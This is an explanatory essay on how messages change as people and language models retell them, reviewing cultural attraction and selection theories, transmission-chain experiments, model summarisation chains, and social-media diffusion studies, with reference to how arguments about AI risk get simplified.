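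Listeners may also supply their own reasons, as some people did with the puzzle. Carlsmith writes that he focuses less than some others on extremely rapid gains in AI capabilities, AI that improves itself and one actor dominating the world. A listener who has heard only the one-sentence version might still assume that his conclusion depends on an AI suddenly making itself far more intelligent. If later convinced that this can't happen, the listener may reject the conclusion without having considered any of Carlsmith's premises.

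## Why do some versions of a message outlast others?

People could shorten Carlsmith's argument in many ways, but "AI will wipe us out" seems more likely to last than "safe AI may be harder to build than unsafe AI". Perhaps people who hear different versions tend to turn them into the same one when they retell them. Or perhaps people hear several versions and pass on the one they prefer, more or less unchanged. Researchers who study cultural change have argued since the 1990s about which process matters more.

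### Rebuilding a message

In his 1996 book *Explaining Culture*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber emphasized the changes tellers make. He complained, in a passage quoted in *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution*, that other approaches treat transmission as replication and "consider alterations in transmission as accidents". In Sperber's view, people rarely copy what they hear. They use what they already know to work out what the speaker meant, and later build their own version.

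When people who retell a message tend to change it in the same direction, versions that started out different move toward the same one, known in cultural attraction theory as an attractor. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a student taking notes. If the lecturer misspells a word, the student writes it correctly, because she is recording the word rather than copying the letters. Other students will probably make the same correction, so their notes resemble one another more closely than they resemble what the lecturer wrote.

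The direction of change can come from people's minds or from their surroundings. Children hear "red" used for many shades, but human color vision makes some of these stand out, so speakers end up with similar ideas of a typical red. Color vision helps less with "indigo", so people interpret that word more variably. Where its meaning is stable, the reason may be that everyone has seen indigo-dyed cloth. Color vision is a psychological cause of attraction, and the cloth is an environmental one. For messages about risk, a shared tendency to remember dangers would be a psychological cause, while a newspaper's limit on headline length would be an environmental one.

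Claidière and colleagues treat an attractor as a statistical pattern, a description of where versions tend to end up. It doesn't cause them to end up there, just as the average retirement age doesn't make anyone stop working. Saying that alarming versions are an attractor only restates that messages tend to become alarming, without explaining why.

### A balanced version and a stock version

Suppose a message about a new technology has two versions. The balanced version gives the technology's benefits and dangers, and the stock version is a familiar warning that scientists have gone too far. Each retelling has a 0.30 probability of turning a balanced message into the stock one, and a 0.05 probability of turning a stock message back into the balanced one.

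If every chain starts with the balanced version, 30 percent of messages are the stock version after one retelling. At the next retelling, 95 percent of those stay stock and 30 percent of the balanced ones become stock, which brings the stock share to 49.5 percent. The share reaches 76 percent after five retellings and settles at 0.30/(0.30 + 0.05), or about 86 percent. Chains that start with the stock version settle at the same share.

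Any message can still change after the shares of balanced and stock messages level off. At each step, about 4 percent of all messages turn from balanced to stock and about 4 percent turn from stock to balanced, so the shares stay the same. The two probabilities don't show why messages change, since faulty memory, a taste for drama or an editor with little space could all produce them.

The same arithmetic applies to chains that settle at their tellers' priors. In *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) count experiments with such chains as studies of attraction. But an attractor doesn't have to match what tellers believe, because people also repeat clichés and jokes, whether or not they believe them.

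### Choosing among copies

The main alternative comes from Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson, Joseph Henrich and others, who adapted mathematical models from population genetics. They describe culture largely as selection among fairly faithful copies. Acerbi and Mesoudi give the example of baby names, which parents mostly choose from those already in use. In this approach, a version can spread because people tend to favor the kind of information it contains, which is called a content bias.

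Suppose that nobody alters either version of the message about technology, but each stock message reaches twice as many new tellers as each balanced one. The table compares the share of stock messages in this case with the share in the earlier example, to show how the two processes differ.

| Retellings | Tellers change messages, none stock at first | Tellers copy faithfully, none stock at first | Tellers copy faithfully, 1% stock at first |
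|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 2% |
| 5 | 76% | 0% | 24% |
| 10 | 85% | 0% | 91% |
| Long run | 86% | 0% | nearly 100% |

Selection can only favor a version that someone has already told. Once a few people tell that version, selection can eliminate all the others. When tellers rebuild messages instead, they keep producing some balanced ones.

The best argument for attraction is that retelling is too unfaithful for copying to explain why any version lasts. If each unit of information independently had a 20 percent chance of being lost in a retelling, roughly the rate in the triclosan chains, a ten-unit message would survive one retelling intact only about 11 percent of the time (0.8<sup>10</sup>). Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, adds that people pass on ideas largely through argument, conversation and selective trust, which may not be meant to reproduce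 ideas faithfully. Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, use simulations to show that changes in a shared direction can alone make a population of versions stable.

Henrich and Boyd gave the best defence of selection, in a model that Acerbi and Mesoudi describe. In this model, selection determines which version wins after attraction has limited the versions that exist. Some people think of the moon as a being with intentions, others think of it as a big rock, and views in between soon turn into one or the other. If this attraction is strong, only those two views remain, and people pass them on reliably. Even a slight preference for learning from people who think the moon is a rock will then eventually spread that view to everyone, although more of the in-between views may turn into the other one.

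However, Claidière and Sperber objected that views in this model never escape an attractor once they are near it. Views do escape in the two-version example, where the result depends on both how tellers change messages and which ones they repeat. If the balanced version reaches twice as many new tellers as the stock one, while tellers keep changing messages at the same rates, the stock version settles at 54 percent instead of 86. Even a strong preference for balance doesn't eliminate it. This example seems to describe most talk about risk better than the model does, because people both alter messages and choose which ones to repeat.

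Attraction and selection should produce different evidence. If attraction is at work, balanced messages should change much more often than stock ones, even when each teller receives only one message and has to pass it on. In simulations by Acerbi and colleagues, versions far from the attractor also change more than versions close to it, while ordinary copying errors are about the same size at any distance from it. If selection is at work, balanced and stock messages may change equally rarely, but people who can choose between them should repeat the stock one more often.

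Researchers also have to rule out random errors. Derex and colleagues describe chains in which people tried to match the size of a hand axe in a picture. Errors too small to see accumulated, and the sizes in different chains spread further apart. A model of such errors predicts this growing spread but no change in the average. Random errors are therefore a poor explanation when many chains drift the same way, as the nuclear power chains did.

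In the usual single-line chain, tellers have no rival messages to choose between, so these experiments are more likely to find attraction than selection. When people do have a choice, selection can matter more. In *Cultural selection drives the evolution of human communication systems*, Tamariz, Ellison and colleagues (2014) had four groups of eight people play a simple communication game, and selection explained most of what happened. Players seemed to keep using their own signs unless they came across a better one.

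Acerbi and Mesoudi see no deep conflict between the two approaches, partly because whether tellers have selected or transformed something can depend on what researchers count as the thing transmitted. Tellers who drop the reassuring statements from a message about a sweetener have transformed the message, but they have selected the warnings and left them unchanged if each statement counts as a separate item. Most of the evidence that messages become more negative fits either description. The case for transformation is clearer when tellers turn an ambiguous event into a bad one, as they did in the experiment by Bebbington and her co-authors.

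### Bloodletting

For centuries, draining a patient's blood was one of the main treatments in Western medicine. *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting* (Miton, Claidière and Mercier, 2015) considers three explanations for its popularity. It may have worked, prestigious ancient physicians may have persuaded people that it did, or human psychology may make the idea appealing. In a database of anthropological records, Miton and colleagues found that many unrelated cultures let blood, in different ways and for different complaints. Western physicians can't have persuaded all of them, and one treatment is unlikely to have worked for so many different problems.

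They then ran three chain experiments in the United States, where bloodletting is not an ordinary treatment. In the first two, stories about bloodletting lasted longer than stories about some other common therapies, and the variants that did best were also the most successful worldwide. In the third, a story about an accidental cut could turn into a story about bloodletting.

The third result is the best evidence of attraction, because tellers added a cure that the original did not contain. In the other two results, longer survival may just mean that people forgot the rival therapies sooner. However, the participants had probably heard of bloodletting, so some may have drawn on what they knew of medical history. Such knowledge is less likely to explain why the successful variants matched those in the rest of the world.

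### Threat and disgust

For *Origins of sinister rumors* (2018), Timothy Blaine and Pascal Boyer removed memory from the process almost entirely by having people select sentences instead of recalling them. According to a summary by the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), each chain began with eight sentences about a product, such as hair dye or running shoes. Two sentences described a threat, two described some other drawback and four were neutral. Twenty-five people chose seven sentences to share, the next 25 chose six of those, and so on for five rounds.

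Threats survived best, even when the sentences called the danger rare or put its probability at 2 percent. In another version, they narrowly outlasted benefits that 95 percent of users could expect. When asked which sentences they wanted to know more about, people also favored threats, choosing unlikely ones 63 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for other drawbacks and 34 percent for likely benefits.

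Washington University in St. Louis' *New research by Blaine and Boyer in Evolution and Human Behavior* calls the results for unlikely threats surprising because people might be expected to share what is useful. But a 2 percent chance of a burned scalp can matter more to a buyer than a 95 percent chance of shinier hair, so mentioning the threat may well be useful. To find out whether people ignore probability, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the threat the same.

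People may also mention dangers to seem well informed. *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence* (Boyer and Parren, 2015) reports five studies in which people judged which of two sources knew more. They tended to pick the one that had mentioned a danger. Other kinds of negative information didn't explain the effect. This fits the finding by Melumad and her co-authors that tellers become more negative when they want to offer guidance.

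The audience matters too. *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission* (Stubbersfield, 2022) reviews experiments in which people preferred to share positive stories with strangers and shared negative ones more readily only with friends. In another experiment, negative material had an advantage only when the listener was absent. Blaine and Boyer's participants picked sentences on a screen, so they had little reason to worry about spoiling anyone's mood.

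Eriksson and Coultas separately tested how people choose which urban legends to read, how they remember them and how they choose which to pass on. Participants favored disgusting material at all three stages. Acerbi and Mesoudi note that the less disgusting material vanished by the end of the chains when people could only choose stories and not alter them, but some of it survived when people had to retell the stories from memory. They suggest that choosing stories had a larger effect than retelling them, although the tasks were too different for a precise comparison.

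The preference for disgust may not be universal. Stubbersfield reports that in a later study, Indian participants remembered disgusting stories no better than others and preferred to share stories that evoked happiness or surprise. American participants still preferred to share the disgusting ones. In another experiment, participants passed on emotionally arousing stories more faithfully, whatever the emotion. Disgust may therefore be only one of several emotions that can make a story arousing enough to last.

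Small preferences at each stage can add up. Suppose an alarming version is 1.2 times as likely as a calm one to attract a reader, 1.2 times as likely to be remembered and 1.2 times as likely to be shared by someone who remembers it. It is then 1.73 times (1.2<sup>3</sup>) as likely to survive one retelling and about 15 times as likely to survive five. If people are instead slightly reluctant to share it, so that the calm version is 1.2 times as likely to be shared, the alarming version is only about 2.5 times as likely to survive five retellings. With the same reluctance online, where people can forward a message without remembering it, the alarming version would have no advantage, because the reluctance would cancel out the extra attention.

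This may happen in practice as well as in the arithmetic. Stubbersfield concludes that the evidence that people favor threats is stronger for attention and memory than for sharing, and cites later experiments in which threatening material had a greater advantage when people retold stories from memory than when they only chose which to share.

### Social information and prestige

Stories about relationships between people also last well. Acerbi and Mesoudi describe an experiment in which Mesoudi and colleagues passed several stories down the same chains. The social stories stayed largely intact while the others almost disappeared, and neither kind was distorted much. In Stubbersfield's experiments with urban legends, people recalled social information better than information about threats, but they didn't prefer it when choosing what to read or share. If the same is true of news about AI,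 people may remember a feud between two company founders longer than a warning about what their companies are building.

The teller's standing appears to matter less than the content, at least for memory. *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* describes an experiment in which 163 British and American participants each heard two invented creation stories of about 850 words. A speaker with a prestigious English accent read one, and a speaker with a low-prestige regional accent read the other. After a five-minute distraction, participants retold both stories.

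Participants recalled only 14 percent of the pieces of information they were given. A prestigious accent multiplied the odds of recall by 1.16, which would raise a 14 percent chance to roughly 16 percent. Information relevant to survival multiplied the odds by 1.86, and information that violated expectations about living things multiplied them by 7.56. The effects of social and negative information fell between those two. The accent helped most with information that had no special appeal, which suggests that people rely on a speaker's prestige when the content itself does little to attract them.

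This is a rather weak test of prestige, because an accent may suggest social class without suggesting knowledge, and participants had no need to trust the narrator of an invented creation story. A listener deciding whether to believe a forecast about AI has more reason to care whether a leading researcher made it. Each retelling was also a single step, and participants could not choose what to hear or pass on. The measured biases and other known factors together explained only about 11 percent of the variation in recall. Differences between participants and between pieces of information explained much more, so it would be hard to predict from these biases alone which sentence of a message will survive.

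### Is the theory circular?

Critics can object that researchers call a version attractive because it spreads, and then say that it spreads because it is attractive. The theory's vocabulary makes this mistake easy. *What are cultural attractors?* (Buskell, 2017) distinguishes four uses of "attractor". Acerbi and Mesoudi complain that Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber use "attraction" so broadly that it covers any directional change, including selection. No result could count against a theory of attraction in that sense.

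Sperber answered that anyone who calls something an attractor still has to explain it by identifying the causes that bias tellers' changes. This avoids the circle only if researchers can identify those causes without first looking at what spread. They could then predict where chains will settle and test the prediction by starting chains on opposite sides of that point. In the two-version example, they could estimate the two probabilities from single retellings by one group of people and predict that the stock version's share would settle at 86 percent in longer chains. After ten retellings by new participants, the stock version should appear in about 85 percent of chains that began with the balanced version and about 86 percent of those that began with the stock version. If the two sets of chains stayed far apart, the prediction would have failed.

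A few experiments come close to this standard. Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013), in *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, taught people made-up color words and used each learner's answers to teach the next. The first learner in each chain received random pairings of words and shades, but across 13 learners the words came to divide up the colors much as real languages do. Linguists had already described those patterns, so the researchers could compare their results with an independent endpoint. However, the learners already knew the color words of their own language, which may have contributed to the match. The worldwide records of bloodletting provided a similar independent check.

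Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, went further by varying the suspected cause and recording their predictions in advance. In their experiment, 480 people in 40 chains fed colored nutrients to nine plants on a screen and left advice for later participants. The best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient, the cheapest kind. The plants were gray in half the chains and colored in the rest, so that people could match nutrients to plants by color, although matching did not improve the score.

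As predicted, scores improved more along the chains with gray plants, by about 17 points per generation, than along those with colored plants, where the 3-point gain was not statistically significant. The most common solution for colored plants was to match the colors, which cost about five times as much as the best solution. But the researchers also wrongly predicted that people with gray plants would pay more attention to earlier participants' scores when choosing whose advice to follow. The matching solution also made up only 16 percent of those passed on, so its appeal was limited.

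Saral and his co-authors could change a solution's appeal without changing whether it worked. An equivalent experiment on risk messages would vary how well a warning fits a familiar story while keeping the stated danger and evidence the same. The triclosan and nuclear power experiments didn't do this, and each topic had only one set of original articles, so they can't show whether a more reassuring message and a more alarming one about the same hazard would have converged as they were retold.

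## Do language models change messages in the way people do?

Researchers can run thousands of chains more cheaply with language models than with people, which makes it easier to test whether different versions of a message converge. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns patterns from a very large body of mostly human writing. Forgetting explains many of the losses in Bartlett's chains, but it can't explain what a model leaves out, because the whole previous message is available to the model while it writes.

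Chains of models also matter in their own right, because models now summarize much of what people read. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, describe news reports that one model condenses, another rewrites and a third adapts for a new audience, so that the reader sees only the last version. They give no figure for how common such chains are, but a single summary is also a retelling.

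### Stories that people had already retold

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave ChatGPT-3 (version of 9 January 2023) the material from five earlier experiments on people. They ran five chains for each experiment. In each chain, they asked the model to shorten a story, then to shorten its summary, and then to shorten that second summary.

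Bebbington and her co-authors had used one of the stories, about a young woman's flight to Australia, with people. ChatGPT kept about 12 percentage points more of the negative events than of the positive ones. It also made most of the ambiguous events negative. In one ambiguous event, a man takes an old woman's bag, either to help her or to rob her. With product descriptions like those Blaine and Boyer had used, statements about threats survived about 52 percentage points more often than other statements.

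People may notice dangers because missing one could harm them, but a model has no history of facing danger. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that it learned the pattern from text written by people who already favored this kind of content. Derex and colleagues take the result as a sign that biases seen in laboratories also operate in ordinary human culture. That seems plausible, although the model may simply have learned that story summaries should include what went wrong.

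The five chains in each experiment differed only through random variation in one model's output, a bit like one person retelling the same story five times. The results are therefore better evidence of how ChatGPT handled these stories than of how it would handle others. Most of the change also came with the first summary, and later versions stayed much the same, so a single summary would have shown the same biases.

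In *Who Remembers What?*, Acharjee, Aich and colleagues (2025) gave people and models the same task, a chain of five summaries of 50 to 60 words each. An automated measure rated how far the last summary followed logically from the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.46 for people and between 0.66 and 0.82 for the models, so by this measure the models kept the meaning better. However, the paper concludes that chains made only of models drifted the most, which contradicts its own results, so the comparison needs repeating. Mixed chains of people and models also scored well, but they had only two summaries, so there was less opportunity for the meaning to change.

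### Different instructions, different endings

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues looked for attractors in chains of 50 steps. They used six models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Llama, and 20 starting texts. The models had to rephrase each text without changing its meaning, write a new one inspired by it, or continue it. Software scored every version for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty and length.

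To locate an attractor, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial one:

final score = I + s × initial score

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating this calculation leads from any starting value to the same point, I / (1 − s). The strength of this attractor is 1 − s. Suppose positivity is scored from −1 to 1, and I is 0.4 and s is 0.2. The calculation takes a gloomy text from −0.5 to 0.3 and a cheerful one from 0.9 to 0.58. Repeating it would eventually bring both to 0.5.

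Perez and his co-authors found an attractor in every condition, but their method finds one whenever the line is flatter than 45 degrees, and random error in the scores would also flatten it. The differences in strength are more informative. Attraction was weakest when the models had to preserve the meaning and strongest when they had to continue the text. Toxicity fell to almost nothing. Positivity largely kept its original spread under the instruction to rephrase but changed more under the looser ones, and it settled at a lower point for one of the Llama models than for most of the others. So language models may not push the tone of a message in any single direction.

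In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. Translating through French distorted the texts only a little, but translating through Thai distorted them a lot. One chain through Thai began with a lorry driver who was fined for dropping slabs that wrecked a passing car. After ten rounds, the text said that a bus had been fined. After 50, the bus was receiving compensation and the story included an explosion. The models added the explosion without any apparent reason to frighten anyone. Stricter instructions and a setting that made the models' word choices less random both reduced the distortion.

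How accurately models pass on a message also depends on their instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critical review of social simulations that use language models, reports a rerun of an earlier telephone game with 15 models in a line. In the original game, each model was told to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". When the researchers removed those words, the message drifted away from the original significantly faster. It drifted about as fast when they told the models to be as inaccurate as possible as when they gave no instruction about accuracy, but the difference was close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.079), so the two conditions may not be equivalent.

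The same researchers showed six recent models the instructions from hundreds of published simulations and asked what each experiment was about. The models answered correctly in 65 percent of cases, and in about 73 percent for studies of how information and misinformation spread. A model that recognizes a telephone game might produce the distortions that textbooks describe. This is a serious problem for researchers who use models in place of people, but less of a problem for those studying how models change a text, since people who ask for a summary give instructions too.

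### A hundred retellings of a news story

Ghafouri and Ferrara studied a wider range of changes than the other researchers, but they used only one model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps each from every starting text. At each step, they told the model that it had received the text from an AI agent and asked it to share the important parts with the next agent.

The first experiment used an invented 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. The story contained 26 pieces of information, such as names, dates, costs and quotations. On average, 8.8 of them remained, in a text of about 50 words. This loss of about two thirds is close to the 70 percent in Allport and Postman's chains, although the people in those chains lost that much in only five or six retellings.

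Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived, and sums of money lasted well. Percentages and quotations mostly disappeared within three steps, and the number of hedges and claims attributed to particular people halved after one step. Asking the model to write the final version for a human reader did not restore any of the lost details.

Most messages go through far fewer than 100 steps. *From Storytelling to Facebook*, a study of human retelling, describes three as standard. The early loss of hedges is therefore more relevant to ordinary reading than the text after 100 steps. The experiment also didn't include a single summary made directly from the original for comparison, so some of the losses may come from shortening alone. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compares a summary of the evidence with a summary of a summary,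 which could separate the effect of shortening from the effect of repeated retelling.

### Do models make claims more certain?

Ghafouri and Ferrara use the term "certainty inflation" for what happens when a tentative claim loses its qualification. Their news story is weak evidence for it. The story had only two hedges, a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase" and a remark that the mayor "acknowledged concerns" about other priorities. Claims by the people in the story disappeared as quickly as the hedges did, so the warning about the budget may have vanished along with the word "likely" rather than become more certain.

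They tested certainty more directly with ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight. The most cautious text called the connection "speculative", while the most confident called weight loss a "biological certainty". On a 0-to-10 assertiveness scale, the texts initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, all ten scored close to 4.4, with a gap of 0.6 points between the highest and lowest. The cautious texts rose by up to 1.8 points, and the most confident ones fell by up to 2.6.

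So certainty increased in the cautious texts but fell in the confident ones. This is compatible with the loss of hedges in the news story, since a model could remove "might" from one text and add "may" to another. However, the texts differed in more than tone. The most extreme one said that sweeteners had eliminated the need for sugar, so a chain that dropped this claim would have removed a falsehood as well as some confidence.

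Moderate confidence is an improvement only when the evidence is moderate. A text that correctly states that smoking causes lung cancer, or correctly presents a claim as a wild guess, would become less accurate if a chain moved its confidence toward 4.4.

Other studies from 2026 suggest that models tend to remove qualifications when condensing a text and add them when answering criticism. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) reports that 62.5 percent of model summaries presented an unresolved ambiguity in a conversation as settled. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, similarly found that systems that condense conversations into stored memories turned a casual, hedged remark into a confident assertion. But in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), a model that had to revise its reports in response to criticism softened its claims. All three reports that reached a third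 draft gained hedges, and one went from about two per thousand words to about nine.

### Competing arguments

Ghafouri and Ferrara also gave the model balanced texts. One described three views of how organizations should handle personal data and said that every approach had drawbacks. By the end, the average version contained fewer than one of the three views, and only 59 percent of versions still acknowledged a trade-off. The model rarely took a side, but it often replaced the disagreement with a framework, such as a list of factors to balance.

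Two other texts each contained four arguments. One text was about allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes, and the other was about inviting a controversial speaker to a university. Earlier research on public opinion and a model's ratings suggested that two arguments in each text were strong and two were weak. The researchers chose eight key words or phrases from each argument and counted how many remained. On average, about two of the eight remained from a strong argument and about one from a weak argument. Arguments for and against the proposals kept about the same number.

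When each argument went down a chain alone, the strong ones had little or no advantage. When arguments competed, the weak ones lost 15 percentage points more of their content than they did alone, and the strong ones lost only 3 more, but with just eight arguments this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Ghafouri and Ferrara write that weaker arguments "disappear". Their averages show only that these arguments shrank more, although an average of one phrase could include many chains in which nothing was left. Counting phrases would also miss an argument that survived in different words.

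### Calmer messages

Strong emotion faded as well. The researchers wrote several versions of a social media post about leaving a job, and a model rated the emotional intensity of each from 1 to 7. The most excited version's rating fell from 6.75 to 3.65, while a moderately excited version's fell only from 4.02 to 3.17.

In another experiment, each version of the post expressed a different emotion. The table shows how often the original emotion was still the main one after 100 steps, and again after the model then rewrote the post for a human reader.

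| Original emotion | After 100 steps | After rewriting for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Anxiety lasted through 100 retellings, then mostly disappeared in the single step that produces what people read, usually turning into hope. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the model took being helpful to a person to mean being positive. This could matter a great deal for warnings, since people would read them after that step. But a post from someone nervous about a new job invites encouragement in a way that a report about a chemical leak does not. The model that classified the posts also had to choose one of five emotions, so a post with only a trace of anxiety could still count as anxious.

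Disgust nearly disappeared, which seems very different from the human chains in which disgusting urban legends survived best. But this post expressed moral revulsion, and in the large study of human retellings by He and colleagues, disgust was also one of the emotions that survived least well.

### What readers made of the results

For each kind of text, about 200 people read either originals or versions that had gone through the chain and the final rewriting. Readers of the original library story answered 81 percent of the factual questions correctly, compared with 42 percent for readers of the final version, mostly because the final version had lost some of the facts. Hardly any of its readers could say how many jobs the project would create, because the chains had usually dropped the number. These readers noticed that something was missing and rated the story as less informative.

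Readers rated the final versions of the sweetener texts as more credible than the originals. On a seven-point scale, credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for a cautious text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for a confident one. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that when AI retells a text, the text becomes more authoritative but loses its substance. They may be right, but they found the gain in credibility with the sweetener texts and the drop in factual recall with a different text, the library story. The original sweetener texts were also unnaturally hesitant or boastful, so almost any normal rewording might have seemed more credible.

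People who read the final version of the text about the university speaker found it much less balanced than the original. They also rated safety as a more important consideration (4.43 compared with 4.00 on a five-point scale), but were no less willing to let the speaker come. Apparently, a calmer message can still draw readers' attention more strongly to a danger.

### What this could mean for AI risk arguments

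Messages in the human chains often became more negative, while Gemini's chains moved toward moderate certainty and mild emotion. These results may be compatible, because a model can keep a danger in a message and describe it calmly. "The sweetener may give some users headaches" has a signal of 1 because it contains no favorable statement, but it would not alarm many people. ChatGPT tended to keep threatening statements over others, while Gemini mostly moderated how the surviving text sounded. The two studies also used different models and instructions, and either could explain part of the difference.

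None of these experiments used an argument about AI risk, so applying their results to one is an inference. Suppose one writer says that advanced AI will certainly kill everyone, and another says that there may be a small chance of disaster but the evidence is limited. If certainty converged as it did in the sweetener texts, both arguments might end up as "Experts warn that advanced AI could pose serious risks." The chain would have softened the first argument and strengthened the second, and a reader of both summaries might think the two writers agreed.

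The reasons could change too. If models drop the less persuasive parts of an argument, a summary of Carlsmith's argument might mention the disaster but leave out the premise that safe systems will be harder to build than unsafe ones. However, Ghafouri and Ferrara tested competing arguments, and a model might treat interdependent premises differently.

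## How well do laboratory chains represent the spread of messages in the world?

Outside the laboratory, people may hear several versions of an argument about AI risk, ask questions about it, look up the original or never mention it to anyone. The standard chain allows none of this, and each omission is likely to bias its results.

| What a linear chain leaves out | Likely effect on the results |
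|---|---|
| Several sources for each listener | Too much loss, because nobody else can supply what one teller dropped |
| Questions to the teller | Too much loss and misunderstanding |
| A choice whether to pass the message on | Too many dull messages survive, and the results miss any preference for sharing good or bad news |
| Access to the original | Too much accumulated error |
| Reputation | Too much error, because tellers lose nothing by being wrong |
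| Interest in the subject | Too much forgetting, but perhaps too little deliberate slanting |

Most of these omissions should make chains less accurate than ordinary communication. Derex and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who learned once from each of two demonstrators passed material on better than people who learned twice from the same one. Being able to ask questions may matter less than expected, since people in the triclosan chains could ask as many as they liked and still lost most of the content. The effect on tone is harder to predict. People who care about a hazard may remember it better, but they also have more reason to exaggerate it or play it down.

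### Retelling a story and sharing it

In *From Storytelling to Facebook*, Acerbi tested the choice to pass on a message and used the same stories in two experiments. In the first, 1,080 people in the UK formed chains of three and retold a short story from memory. There were 120 chains each for negative, threatening and disgusting content. Half of the chains received a version with that content, and half a neutral version. In the disgust story, for example, a disease in a hospital came either from contaminated feces in the toilets or from people touching one another.

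In the second experiment, another 1,200 people read the original stories and said whether they would share them. Half imagined posting anonymously on a large site such as Reddit, and half imagined sharing with friends.

| Content | Retelling from memory | Sharing anonymously | Sharing with friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Advantage | Advantage | Advantage |
| Threatening | Advantage | No significant difference | No significant difference |
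| Disgusting | No significant difference | Disadvantage | No significant difference |

Acerbi suggests that content biases may be stronger when people retell a story than when they share it, because sharing doesn't rely on memory. The evidence for this is thin. The odds of sharing were about 26 percent higher for the threatening story than for its neutral version in the anonymous condition, and 18 percent higher among friends. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the experiment could easily have missed differences this size. The result for retelling also depended on how recall was scored. People remembered more of the whole story when it contained a threat, but the threatening detail itself survived no better than the neutral detail it replaced.

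The advantage of negative content is more convincing because it appeared in all three conditions. However, the experiment used only one story for each kind of content, and the negative story differed from its neutral version more than the others did. It also had no positive version, so it can't show that people prefer bad news to good news.

People were usually unwilling to share the stories. They agreed to share about 27 percent of the time anonymously and 18 percent of the time with friends, perhaps partly because they had their reputations to consider. In an ordinary chain, everyone would have had to pass the story on.

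### Copying on Facebook

People who share a post with a button don't change its wording. Before Facebook had a share button, users copied and pasted text into their own status updates and often edited it. Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014), in *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, traced thousands of these texts between 2009 and 2011, with more than 460 million copies.

One popular text said that nobody should die because they can't afford health care, and asked readers to post it for the rest of the day. About 89 percent of its copies were exact. If every copy had that chance of being exact, the full text would stay unchanged through ten steps about 31 percent of the time (0.89<sup>10</sup>). At the rate of loss in the triclosan chains, even a single unit of information would last ten steps 11 percent of the time.

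Edits still accumulated, so copies further down a line differed more from the first version. Many of the changes probably had little to do with meaning. A four-word phrase in the middle of the most popular version appeared in 70 percent of the other versions, compared with only 50 percent for one at the end. People may have missed the last words when selecting the text, or added something after pasting it.

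Adamic and colleagues found no sign that texts converged on one best wording, but some phrases helped a version spread. Versions that included a challenge such as "most of you won't copy this, but a few will" averaged about 11 copies, compared with 7 overall. This looks more like selection among fairly faithful copies than like tellers rebuilding a message. However, these were successful texts and most explicitly asked people to copy them, whereas someone who explains an argument to a friend has no text to paste.

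### One broadcast or many steps

The number of steps a message takes to reach a large audience affects how much of it arrives. A television reporter can tell 10,000 people about a study in one step. Word of mouth would take 13 steps to reach as many if each person told two others. If each detail had a 20 percent chance of disappearing at every step, someone at the thirteenth step would have only about a 5 percent chance of hearing a particular detail.

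The reporter may also drop the detail, but then all 10,000 viewers miss it and can't recover it from one another. People at the ends of different chains might be able to, because their chains have lost different details. An eccentric reporter also affects the whole audience, rather than only one chain as an eccentric teller would.

Most online sharing stays close to its source. Goel, Watts and Goldstein, in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, followed seven kinds of product or content, including news links on Twitter, a Facebook application and a paid telephone service. A cascade consisted of a first user and everyone who followed directly or indirectly. Fewer than 4 percent of cascades went beyond one step, and between 94 and 99 percent of users either started independently or were one step from someone who had.

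Large cascades could be different, but studying them takes far more data because they are so rare. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) examined about a billion cascades on Twitter, and only about one in 4,000 reached 100 people. They measured the average number of links between any two people in a cascade, which is about 2 when everybody copies the same source. Even for the largest image and video cascades, the median was below 3. For petitions it was between 7 and 8, possibly because few accounts with huge audiences promote petitions.

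Some of these figures involve guesswork, because Twitter's data credited every repost to the original poster and researchers had to infer who had copied whom. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, rebuilt more than 28,000 Twitter cascades under different assumptions. Of 135 comparisons of the cascades' depth, breadth and average distance, 122 showed significant differences. This is a good reason to distrust exact depths, but it casts much less doubt on the finding that most posts hardly spread, because researchers don't have to guess the path of a post with only one repost or none.

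Facebook's records avoid most of this problem by showing whose post a user clicked to share. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) analyzes about a billion posts that US adults shared around the 2020 election. Only 1.2 percent were shared at least 100 times, and most of these went fewer than five steps. Posts that fact-checkers had rated false relied more on long chains of individual users, even when compared with other posts shared equally often. The researchers think this was probably because Facebook penalized Pages and Groups, but not individual users, for repeated misinformation. If so, long chains reflect a platform's rules as well as the appeal of false claims.

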